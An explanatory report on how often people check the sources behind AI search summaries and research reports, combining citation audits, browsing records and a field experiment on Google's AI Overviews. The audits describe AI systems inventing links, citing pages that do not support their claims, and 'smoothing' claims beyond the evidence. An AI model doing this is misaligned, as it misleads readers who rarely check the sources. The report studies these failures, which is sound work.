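# Whether readers check the sources behind AI-generated summaries and reports

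## What checking a source involves, and how often it would turn up an error

Search engines and chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs, the programs behind ChatGPT and Gemini) now answer many questions in their own words, with links to the web pages they draw on. Readers can use the links to compare the text with its sources, and Google relies on them to do so. The small print under its AI answers reads "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald. Researchers have used browsing records, experiments and surveys to study whether readers follow that advice.

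Whether readers check sources matters for AI safety as well as for search. An AI system that only reads and reports still affects the world through the people who believe it, so its safety depends partly on whether they catch its mistakes.

### Three products and their links

An AI summary is a short text that a language model writes from several web pages, with links to them. The most widely seen is Google's AI Overview, which usually appears above the ordinary search results and reaches more than two billion people. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The median Overview had eight links. According to Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, most such links lead to a particular passage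 of the cited page, so the reader has less text to search.

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity can search the web and cite sources in their answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) examined nine such systems as they were in July 2025. All nine placed references in the text. Six also showed them in a sidebar, and five in a footer. Seven showed a preview when the cursor rested on a reference. Five marked references only with numbers, so a reader may have to hover or click to learn what the source is. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, and DeepSeek gave 2.1.

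The third product, the deep research report, is a long text with many citations, written by an AI agent, or often several, that searches and reads the web by itself. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) counted 41 links per report from OpenAI's 2025 agent and 113 from Google's, compared with 3 to 24 per answer from ordinary models with web search.

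### The steps of a check

Checking means opening a cited source and comparing it with the statement it should support. A click on a citation suggests that a reader did this but doesn't prove it. The reader has to notice the citation, open it, find the relevant passage, compare it with the statement, and correct or discard the statement if the two disagree.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The page may be behind a paywall. The passage may be hard to find, especially in a video, and YouTube is the site that Overviews cite most often, with 5.5% of all links in Xu and colleagues' data. A hurried reader may also miss a difference between the Overview and its source. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, whereas in the cited text the spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit. A reader who does notice a discrepancy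 may still decide that it hardly matters.

What a check can find depends on what is wrong with the source.

- **The source does not exist.** The link is dead, or the model made it up. The reader finds out on opening it.
- **The source exists but does not support the statement.** Google's Overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley museum to 1987; it opened in May 1986. Of the three linked pages, the Miami Herald article reports, one was a Facebook post without a date, one was a travel blog with an inexact one, and the third was a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. This fault comes out only at the comparison.
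- **The source supports the statement and is itself wrong.** The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place, with himself as the winner. A day later Google's answer listed him first among tech journalists in the sport. Anyone who checked that answer against his post would have found perfect agreement.

### The share of errors that survives

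One multiplication ties the steps together:

share of errors that survive = 1 − (chance that the reader checks a false statement × chance that the check exposes it × chance that the reader then acts)

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a reader meets 100 false statements and checks 20 of them. Three quarters of those checks expose the error, and the reader acts on 80% of the 15 errors found, or 12. The other 88 errors remain (1 − 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.88). The share of errors the reader acts on can't exceed the smallest of the three rates, which here is the 20% checking rate. Even if every check exposed the error and the reader acted on every one, 80 errors would remain because the reader didn't check those statements.

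The first factor concerns false statements only, and average checking rates can mislead about it. Suppose a text has 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, and the reader checks 100 in all, an average rate of 10%. A reader who picks at random will check about 10 of the false ones. A reader with a good nose, half of whose checks land on false statements, will check 50 of them, and the first factor is then 50% at the same average rate. It can go the other way as well: if the false statements sound ordinary and the true ones surprising, the reader may spend nearly every check on truths. In symbols,

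P(check | false) = P(false | check) × P(check) / P(false).

A low average rate therefore leaves open how many errors get through, until someone also measures what readers choose to check.

Audits of AI texts bear mainly on the second factor. They also indicate how often a reader who did check would find something amiss.

### Links that lead nowhere, and missing links

Rao and colleagues tested the links that ten commercial models and agents from 2025 produced for 100 research queries in Chinese and English. (Their counts for the ten add up to 23,269 links, well short of the 53,090 in their abstract.) Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links were dead. The team classed a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it, which was true of 3% to 13% of all links. This method also counts a real page as invented if it vanished before anyone archived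 it.

Deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The first figure covers only two products. Google's invented 13.3% of its links and supplied nearly three quarters of the pair's total, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary models. A typical Google report, with 113 links, would therefore contain about fifteen invented ones. OpenAI's reports had fewer links, and a typical one would contain one or two that were invented.

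In a second test, the same team collected 168,021 links from answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave to expert questions from 32 fields. About 8% of the links were dead, compared with 17.4% of those in Claude's answers on healthcare and medicine.

Dead links seem to be disappearing, at least for the big commercial models. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports. More than 94% of links worked for each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed. A program can also do this part of the check instead of a reader. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small link-testing tool, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all of them.

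A missing citation is harder to deal with because the reader has no source to check. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 8.8% of the 2,848 answers had no citation. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health queries, found a similar rate, 7.3%, in the products people use. The rate was 19.8% for answers obtained through APIs, so audits that test models only that way may not reflect what users see.

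Google's health answers also contain claims with no source to check. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,474 usable Overviews on health questions in September 2026 and split them into 24,060 statements. Of these statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. About 9% of the Overviews cited nothing, rising to 17.6% for questions in the team's high-risk group. The questions were long, though, and on shorter ones Overviews without sources were rarer and less concentrated among risky topics.

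### Pages that do not back the statement

Citation support means that the cited page contains what the AI text attributes to it. Audits of it go back to Liu and colleagues in 2023, whose work *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) calls foundational. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven LLMs lacked full support in their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked it. The unit makes a large difference because a single statement without full support means the whole response lacks it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) put citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across AI search engines and deep research agents.

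For AI Overviews there are three audits from 2026, and they disagree.

| Audit | Questions | Statements judged | Compared with | Share without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries, March–April | 98,020 | Full text of all cited pages, except social media | 11% |
| Webb | SimpleQA, a set of short but hard factual questions | 4,876 | Only the passages that the links point to | 33% |
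| Agnoli and colleagues | HealthBench, a set of realistic health questions, September | 12,175 | Cited pages | 53%, or 43% after a correction for the judge's strictness |

In all three studies, a language model did the judging and people checked a small sample by hand. Differences between the judges account for some of the spread in the results. The model matched the human label on 98 of 100 verdicts in Xu and colleagues' sample, and on 81 of 100 in Agnoli and colleagues'. In 16 of the 19 disagreements in the second sample, the model was harsher than the human, which is why that study's figure was corrected. The corrected share without support is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 31% to 55%. Webb's figure is probably too high, because support elsewhere on the page counted as no support. Webb works for Oumi, a company that sells tools for building such judges, and Google objected that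 the test had "serious holes" and did not resemble real searches.

Xu and colleagues' rate may be too high as well. They could not read Facebook, YouTube and similar pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall from 11% to about 5%. Weather forecasts had also changed by the time the team fetched the pages.

Differences between the questions probably explain more. Half of the trending queries were about sport, and most had three words or fewer, while the median health question had 31 words. The 74 health queries in the trending sample that drew an Overview had one of the best records, with about 5% of claims unsupported, so the topic itself is not the cause. These results suggest that somewhere between one statement in twenty and one in nine lacks support when the query is short and topical, and perhaps two in five when someone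 describes a medical problem at length. A reader may find support less often than these rates imply, because the auditors accepted support from any of the cited pages and the reader will often open just one.

A statement can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it, so these figures are not error rates. Webb found the right answer in 91% of Overviews, but only 39% were both right and fully supported, so most of the correct Overviews contained at least one claim that the linked passages did not support. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between support and accuracy, as scored against criteria written by physicians (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Overviews without any source scored about as well as the rest. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found no sign that chatbots that cite more often are better, but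 it compared only six systems, so it could have detected only a very strong link.

This is partly because models attach citations badly to claims they got right. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of clinical claims, the quotations that Claude Opus 5 supplied fully established 37% of its claims. The share rose to 85% when a second model searched the other text that Opus had retrieved. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through Nvidia's AI-Q, an open-source deep research system, on 20 questions. They attributed 85% of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims with no basis in its material, and the rest were sentences that were faithful to the material but had missing or incomplete citations.

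This affects the survival formula in two ways. A careful reader will find many mismatches that are not factual errors, and one who discards every unsupported sentence will lose many true ones. Clear errors, where the cited page contradicts the statement, are less common. They made up 2.7% of claims in Xu and colleagues' data, or about one for every three Overviews.

### Support in long reports

Deep research reports do no better, and the newest audits suggest that their faults are harder to see. Onweller and colleagues, at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, drew on a pool of 130 research queries and had a model judge whether each cited page supported the facts it was cited for. The pages were almost always reachable and usually on topic, but the share of facts they supported ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) across the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Raising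 the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which let the models search more, lowered that share from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The exact levels are somewhat doubtful. The judge counted "uncertain" as a failure. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so it must sometimes have paired a sentence with a page that wasn't meant to support it. And the team tested the models inside its own agent instead of testing the companies' finished products.

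The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 real citations that three open-weight models attached to answers about biomedical research. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47%, and was the wrong paper in 16%, or in 11% when a different model judged. The failure rate is nearly two in three if partial support counts as a failure, and as low as about one in nine if only wrong papers count.

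*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several sources and has some support in them, but is stronger or broader than the evidence allows. A judge model scored each claim from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially misleading. On the largest of the four question sets, 27% of claims from GPT 5.6 Sol reached that level, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. These figures should probably be discounted, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags. However, the systems ranked in much the same order on all four sets.

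A reader can check a source in good faith and still miss that a claim leaves out a qualification. The reader opens the link, finds a result that broadly supports the claim, and stops reading, but the qualification is further down the page or in a different source. The agents may not have seen it either. GPT 5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited (95 of 496) and worked almost entirely from search snippets, while Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% (34 of 1,458). When the researchers gave both models the full documents and an instruction to match claims to evidence, the share of misleading claims fell by more than half.

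### News answers judged by journalists

Most of these figures depend on one model grading another. The main exception is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. For the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists then graded more than 3,000 answers, a count reported in ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

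Human graders in the EBU-BBC study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems in 31%, as the trade site Journalism.co.uk reported in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, and major errors of accuracy in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing, according to the EBU's press release (2025), which also reports some improvement on an earlier BBC test. These percentages are shares of whole answers, so they aren't directly comparable with rates per statement, and all four assistants have changed since. Still, the human graders, too, found problems with sources more often than problems with facts.

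### Sources that are themselves poor

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often a cited page supports a statement but is itself wrong. The closest available figure is the share of cited pages that are AI-generated. In their audit of four AI assistants, Allaham and Diakopoulos could read 19,154 of the 26,266 cited pages, and detection software flagged about 16% of those as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). The software flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, so the true share is probably higher than 16%.

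*RAG Collapse* (2026) reports a far larger share of ChatGPT's references, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. The type of prompt must explain some of that gap, since the June share was 45.8% for one type in the study and 27.5% for the other.

If a model wrote the cited page, the page may contain the same mistake that another model would make on its own, so it may not be independent evidence. A reader who carries out every step of the check will then come away more confident in the error. A machine-written page can still be accurate, and people also publish false pages, as with Germain's championship.

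## Browsing records: how often people click the sources of AI summaries

The first factor in the survival formula, the chance that a reader checks at all, is hard to observe without influencing it. People tend to be more careful when a researcher sets them a task, and in a survey they may remember being more careful than they were. Browsing records largely avoid both problems because they show what people did on an ordinary day. However, they only record clicks, and a click suggests but doesn't prove that the reader checked the source.

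### The Pew study of March 2025

The best-known figures come from *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) by Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. Pew had browsing data from 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. The data listed the web addresses each person visited in March 2025, including their Google searches and whatever they opened next, but not what Google had displayed. Pew therefore had a scraping service repeat every search between 7 and 17 April and save the first page of results, with the text of any AI summary and up to three of its source links. Of the 68,879 unique searches, 12,593 (18%) came with an AI summary.

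Pew then compared the next address each person visited with the links on the saved page.

| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a link inside the summary | 1% | not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to a site not linked on the page (the remainder) | about 65% | about 69% |

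The 1% in the second row is the most direct measure of checking, but it is based on few clicks. If each search counts as one visit, 1% is about 126 clicks in a month, or between 63 and 189 allowing for rounding. About 58% of the panel, or about 520 people, saw at least one summary that month, so there was roughly one source click for every four people who saw a summary.

The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than 1%, though it is unlikely to be as high as 20%. Pew saved only three source links per summary, so it missed any click on a fourth or later one. Google also changes its summaries, so a page cited in March may have disappeared from the summary by April. But when a link appeared both in the summary and among the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the summary, so its count probably includes some clicks on the ordinary results.

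### Why 8% against 15% is not an effect

In Pew's data, the pages with and without AI summaries answered different kinds of searches. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches with one or two words, 53% of those with ten words or more, and 60% of those that began with a question word. Someone who types the name of a shop usually wants to go to its site, but someone who asks for the date of the next full moon may well have stopped at the results page even before AI summaries existed. News coverage still concentrated on comparing these two groups of pages, and Fortune (2025) announced that AI Overviews were "eating search" and that web creators seemed to have their proof.

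A difference of this kind can produce Pew's figures by itself. Suppose people click a result after 5% of quick factual questions and 16% of all other searches, whether or not they see a summary. If quick questions make up three quarters of the searches with a summary and a tenth of those without, the click rates round to 8% and 15%, as Pew found, even though the summaries have no effect on clicking.

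The technology blog Pixel Envy raised a related objection in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. In Pew's data, 82% of searches produced no AI summary, but some of those results pages must have had older features that also answer questions directly, such as Google's boxed extracts, called featured snippets. Those features would lower the comparison group's click rate and make AI summaries look less harmful to traffic than they are. The bias could therefore run in either direction, and measuring the summaries' effect requires an experiment that removes them at random.

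The 1% figure doesn't depend on this comparison. It measures what people did when they were shown a summary, and would still hold even if summaries had not reduced visits to websites.

### Google's objection

In July 2025, a Google spokesperson told reporters that Pew's method was flawed and that its set of queries was skewed and did not represent search traffic. The following month, Liz Reid, Google's vice president of search, blamed reports of large traffic losses on "flawed methodologies, isolated examples" and changes that came before the AI features. Reid did not name Pew in that passage, which is quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great*. She said total organic clicks had been "relatively stable" for a year.

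The complaint about the queries is partly fair, because 900 people who accept a tracking app are a small group and may not search as others do. But a stable total number of clicks does not contradict Pew, because Pew measured a rate. If 100 searches led to 40 clicks last year and 120 searches lead to 40 clicks now, the rate has dropped from 40% to 33%. The title of Reid's statement, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, suggests that the number of searches is growing.

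Reid also argued that the remaining clicks were worth more because fewer people clicked straight back. Google had made a similar claim in May 2025, and when reporters asked for evidence, a representative had "no data to share", according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. An experiment covered in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) found no measurable difference in how long visitors stayed or how often they went back to search.

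### Google's click data of December 2026

Pew's records are more than a year and a half old, and both the summaries and people's habits may have changed since. Newer figures come from Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. In June 2026 Google began showing owners how often their pages appeared in its AI features, but not how often people clicked on them (*Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*, 2026). It added clicks on 1 December (Loew, 2026, *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates*).

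The reports combine AI Overviews with AI Mode, a separate, conversational form of Google search. According to the definitions quoted in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026), an impression is one showing of a link to the site inside an AI feature, a click is a visit that starts from such a link, and the click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions.

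According to the one summary figure Google published, half of the sites that appear in its AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in Google Search overall. The figure counts all sites equally, regardless of their traffic, and does not measure how large the differences are. The other half do no better in the AI features than in search overall, and they may include the sites with the most traffic.

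Site owners and consultants began comparing numbers within hours. Southern reported a check of ten sites in which the click-through rate for Google's AI features was less than half the web rate (*Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, 2026). Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, examined several publishers' sites in *Google has revealed its AI click data* (2026). On most of them, the click-through rate in AI features was below the site's overall rate. Between the two periods compared, AI impressions rose on every site, while the click-through rate fell on most.

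In *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (2026), Schwartz combined data from about ten other sites. Together they had 165 million impressions in AI features and some 250,000 clicks, a rate of 0.15%. Rates for individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. One site supplied 92.8% of the impressions and 68.5% of the clicks, and without it the combined rate is about 0.66%. Schwartz's own news site had a rate of 0.7% in AI features and 0.4% in search overall, which puts it in Google's favourable half, though both rates are low.

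The broadest collection is *Google AI CTR Benchmarks* (Mankle, 2026), from the marketing agency Siege Media, which analyses the new data from 143 sites by industry and page type. Southern's *Google AI CTR Beat Regular CTR By Page Type, Except On Homepages* (2026) gives a breakdown probably drawn from the same study. AI features had a lower click-through rate than regular results across whole sites, but a higher one on the same pages, for every page type except homepages.

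The two halves of that result look contradictory, but they can both hold. Take a site with a homepage and some articles, again with invented numbers:

- In ordinary search, Google shows the homepage 1,000 times and people click 300 times, mostly because they searched for the site by name. It shows the articles 9,000 times, for 90 clicks. The articles' rate is 1% and the site's is 3.9%.
- In AI features, Google shows the homepage 100 times, for 5 clicks, and the articles 9,900 times, for 198 clicks. The articles' rate is 2% and the site's is about 2%.

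The articles' click rate is twice as high in AI features as in ordinary search results, while the rate for the site as a whole is about half as high. People who search for a site by name have no statement to check, so the article pages better show how readers treat sources. Cited articles are still seldom clicked, but if this breakdown is right, they are clicked at least as readily as the same articles in an ordinary list of results.

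Nearly everyone who has published these numbers has a commercial interest in them. Siege Media offers to get its clients' pages into AI answers, and its website advertises that it helped one client win 250,000 visits from ChatGPT. Such an agency benefits if links in AI answers look valuable. Publishers in dispute with Google over lost traffic have the opposite incentive, and Google has its own interest. The sites mostly belong to clients, acquaintances or volunteers, and none were chosen at random. Seer Interactive (2026), an agency that has tracked click-through rates since the early days of AI Overviews, calls this sort of data "directional". For example, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) notes that Seer's own rate for July 2025 first appeared as 0.57% and then as 1.8% in a later chart.

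### Clicks per what?

Much of the disagreement comes from dividing clicks by different totals. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 Google searches, an AI Overview appears on 200. Each Overview has eight links, the median that Xu and colleagues found in 2026, for a total of 1,600 source links. Two readers each click one of these links. Across all 1,000 searches, people make 320 clicks to websites of any kind, including those two.

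| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per link shown | 2 / 1,600 | 0.125% |
| Clicks per visit to a page with an Overview | 2 / 200 | 1% |
| Clicks per search | 2 / 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Share of all clicks to websites | 2 / 320 | 0.6% |

All four rates describe the same two clicks. Pew reported the rate per visit, while Search Console gives the rate per link shown. With eight links to an Overview, Pew's 1% per visit is about 0.13% per link, close to Schwartz's 0.15%. The match is partly luck, since one large site dominates Schwartz's average and the data include AI Mode.

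Ordinary search results have the same difficulty. Ahrefs' *What is a Good Organic CTR?* (2026), based on more than 422,000 sites, says a whole site's click rate is usually in the low single digits, although the usual figures for a link in the top position are 30% to 40% of the times it appears. The site's average is lower because it includes all the times its pages appeared further down.

Other well-known figures use different denominators. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026), citing an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, reports that 68% of searches between January and April 2026 were zero-click, meaning they led to no outside website. That figure covers searches with and without an AI summary. The 21% in the title of Southern's *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (2026) is the share of one site's clicks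 that came from Google's AI features, which the site estimated by withdrawing from them. A site can get a fifth of its clicks from AI features even if almost nobody who sees its links there opens them, as long as Google shows the links often enough.

Only Google can measure how many readers open a source, because that requires adding up the clicks on all the links in each Overview, but its public statements allow a rough estimate. Google said in 2025 that it handles more than five trillion searches a year, or nearly 100 billion a week. The Blog Herald, citing Ahrefs, says Overviews appear on a fifth of searches. If so, there are about 20 billion Overviews a week, which would produce about 200 million clicks at Pew's rate of 1%. Google says its AI features send "billions of clicks" to the web every week. Two billion would be one click for every ten Overviews.

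That is ten times Pew's rate, and several things could account for the difference. Some of the clicks come from AI Mode, and Pew observed only Americans, early in the product's life. An Overview can also contain a box of news headlines, and Wilson-Beales points out that Google does not say whether it counts clicks on those. Outsiders also cannot verify the billions Google reports, as *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) noted when a Google executive first gave the figure in July. A cautious reading is that between 1% and 10% of Overviews lead to a click on a source, with the best direct measurement at the bottom of that range.

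### Did readers ever open the sources?

Readers of human-written text clicked sources no more often than this 1%. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi and colleagues (2020) logged how readers of the English Wikipedia used its references over a month. About one page view in 300 (0.29%) led to a click on a reference. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on phones.

This figure and Pew's 1% are both rates per page viewed, so they can be compared. People open the sources of AI summaries about three times as often as Wikipedia's references, but this doesn't show that they are three times as careful. People using a search engine are often looking for a website to visit, while Wikipedia readers are already on one. The links in an Overview are also next to a text of a few dozen words, while Wikipedia's references are usually at the bottom of a long article.

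*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar et al., 2024) found a similar habit among Facebook users. In more than 35 million public posts with links from 2017 to 2020, people shared around 75% of the links without clicking on them first. This is a percentage of shares, so it can't be compared with Pew's figure. Checking a claim before passing it on would do the most good to others. Some people may have already read the article elsewhere, which the data would not show. Users shared political links unopened more often when the content was extreme or matched their own views, so they may have been least likely to check the stories they most wanted to be true.

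There is little sign, then, that readers of AI summaries open cited sources less often than readers did before. But Wikipedia's readers could skip the references partly because editors used them, and when one editor corrected an error, it was corrected for everybody. Google generates an Overview in response to a search, often an unusual one, so its reader may be the first person to see that wording, and probably nobody else will check it.

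The other change is that fewer people open a page just to get an answer. Before search engines answered questions themselves, people had to do this, so they saw the author's own words without meaning to check anything. These visits were declining well before AI Overviews. According to The Blog Herald, the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 49% in 2019 to 60% in 2024 and 68% in early 2026. But a featured snippet copied a passage from the page word for word, whereas an AI summary rewrites it and can get it wrong. Pixel Envy mentions an Overview that described a nonexistent Excel feature and cited a Microsoft article for it. The blog compares such links to the notes at the back of a book, which nobody expects the reader to look up.

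### From clicks to checks

Readers who don't open a link haven't checked the statement against that page. The click rate therefore limits how many errors readers can catch through the links, even if they choose well which ones to open. In their audit, Xu and colleagues found about one clear contradiction between text and source for every three Overviews. Suppose that these errors are spread out, so that a third of Overviews contain one, and that every source click falls on a faulty Overview. If readers clicked a source in 1% of all Overviews, they would open one in 3% of the faulty ones (0.01 / 0.33). If they clicked in 10%, they would do so in 30%. To catch the error, they would also have to pick the right link out of eight. The limit would be higher if the errors were concentrated in fewer Overviews, but actual readers must fall well below it, since nobody can always tell which Overviews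 are faulty.

An opened link is much weaker evidence of whether readers check sources, because people click for other reasons. Google says they want to "dig deeper into a topic, explore further or make a purchase", and none of these is a check. Piccardi and colleagues found that Wikipedia readers clicked references more often on short articles and on articles of lower quality, probably because they wanted information the article lacked. References about births, deaths and marriages were also popular, but a log doesn't show whether readers clicked them out of doubt or curiosity.

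Readers can also check a summary without clicking its links. They may know the subject, ask a colleague or search again in different words. Most assistants also show previews of their sources, where a reader can spot a mismatch without clicking. In Pew's data, about 65% of visits to a page with a summary ended in another Google search or a move to a site that the page did not link to. Some of those people may have been looking for a second opinion, while others had moved on to something else.

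## Field experiments that remove AI summaries from search

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, hid AI Overviews from randomly chosen people and recorded what they clicked. This let them test whether the summaries keep people from opening websites. Pew's records could not show this, because searches that produce a summary differ from searches that don't.

### How the experiment worked

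The researchers recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, on a desktop computer. They installed a Chrome extension, which first checked 20 days of browsing history for signs of ordinary use. According to the trade publication PPC Land, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 took part. In *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), Agarwal and Sen registered a plan for about 1,500 participants. They estimated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicks, so the shortfall matters little for the main result.

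The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

- **Ordinary search (396 people).** Google looked as it always does, with Overviews where Google chose to show them.
- **Overviews hidden (374 people).** The extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- **AI Mode (295 people).** The extension sent every search to Google's conversational AI search.

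Each person took part for two weeks, and data collection ended on 10 February. The first two groups made 70,132 searches. Afterwards, more than 95% of the people in those groups said they had noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

Google showed an Overview, or would have shown one, on 42% of these searches. On the other 58%, the extension had nothing to remove, so both groups saw the same kind of page. Those searches work as a placebo test, because if the group with hidden Overviews had clicked more there too, the cause would have to be something else, such as keener readers in that group. The ordinary group made 0.63 outside clicks per search and the group with hidden Overviews made 0.66, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even if the 0.03 difference were real, subtracting it from the main result would still leave Overviews cutting clicks by about a third.

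### The main results, in two versions

Agarwal and Sen released a draft in April 2026 and a revision in June. The numbers differ slightly, and news reports quote both.

| For searches that triggered an Overview | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search, Overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Outside clicks per search, Overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fall in clicks due to the Overview | 38% | 39.8% |
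| Zero-click searches, Overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, Overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Relative rise in zero-click searches | 33% | 34.5% |

The revision covers 68,089 searches in the two groups. It also includes a second phase, in which the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks. Southern reported that clicks fell among people who now saw Overviews and rose among those who no longer did. Sen said in Seufert's podcast episode *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that about 60% of the participants had kept the extension installed for this phase.

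The April figures also indicate that the simpler comparison is only slightly misleading. In the ordinary group, searches with an Overview averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63, a gap of 40%. The experiment estimates that the Overview itself reduced clicks by 38%. Differences between the searches that show Overviews and those that don't could in principle have produced all of Pew's gap, but in this sample they contributed very little.

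Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. Hiding one of these raised outside clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When the Overview was further down, the rates were 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. Google decides the position and may place an Overview lower when the searcher probably wants a website anyway, so these rates don't establish that moving Overviews down would send readers back to the sources.

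The June revision breaks the result down by type of search. Hiding the Overview added 0.26 clicks to informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. PPC Land reports no clear effect on searches for a particular site or for something to buy, though there were fewer of these. The lost clicks are therefore concentrated in searches whose answers are statements a reader could check.

The effect was also larger among people who were comfortable with AI tools. They clicked about as often as less comfortable people when Overviews were hidden, but about 0.14 fewer times per search when Overviews were shown. The effect also appeared larger among people with more trust in AI-generated information, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

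### Clicks on the Overview's own citations

"Outside clicks" in these results means clicks to other websites from anywhere on the results page. The count combines clicks on the Overview's citations with clicks on the ordinary results below it, and the April draft does not separate them.

In a separate article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, Agarwal and Sen, who worked on the study, put the Overview's citations at about 8% of all clicks. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence*, gives about 7% and specifies that this is a share of clicks to outside websites on searches with an Overview. Radsch, a critic of Google's treatment of publishers, was the discussant at a webinar where the paper was presented.

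If the 7% to 8% is a share of the 0.37 clicks, readers made just under three citation clicks per 100 Overviews. If the 8% referred to all searches, the rate would be nearer ten. Pew's 1%, which *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) also reports, is a share of visits. As a share of clicks, it would be about one in nine, slightly more than in the experiment, although Sen told Seufert that the experiment's share was higher than Pew's. The experiment's participants clicked on links of every kind about three times as often as Pew's did, perhaps because they were active desktop users.

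Based on the June figures, 100 searches that trigger an Overview lead to roughly 62 clicks on ordinary results when the Overview is hidden and about 34 when it is shown. The Overview's citations get about 3 clicks, which make up for about one in ten of the 28 lost.

Most of those lost visits were ordinary readings of a source rather than checks on AI text, since a results page without an Overview has no AI text to check. In 19 of every 100 such searches, the Overview reduced the number of these visits from at least one to zero. The experiment didn't address whether people end up with more false beliefs as a result, which would depend on how often the source pages themselves are misleading.

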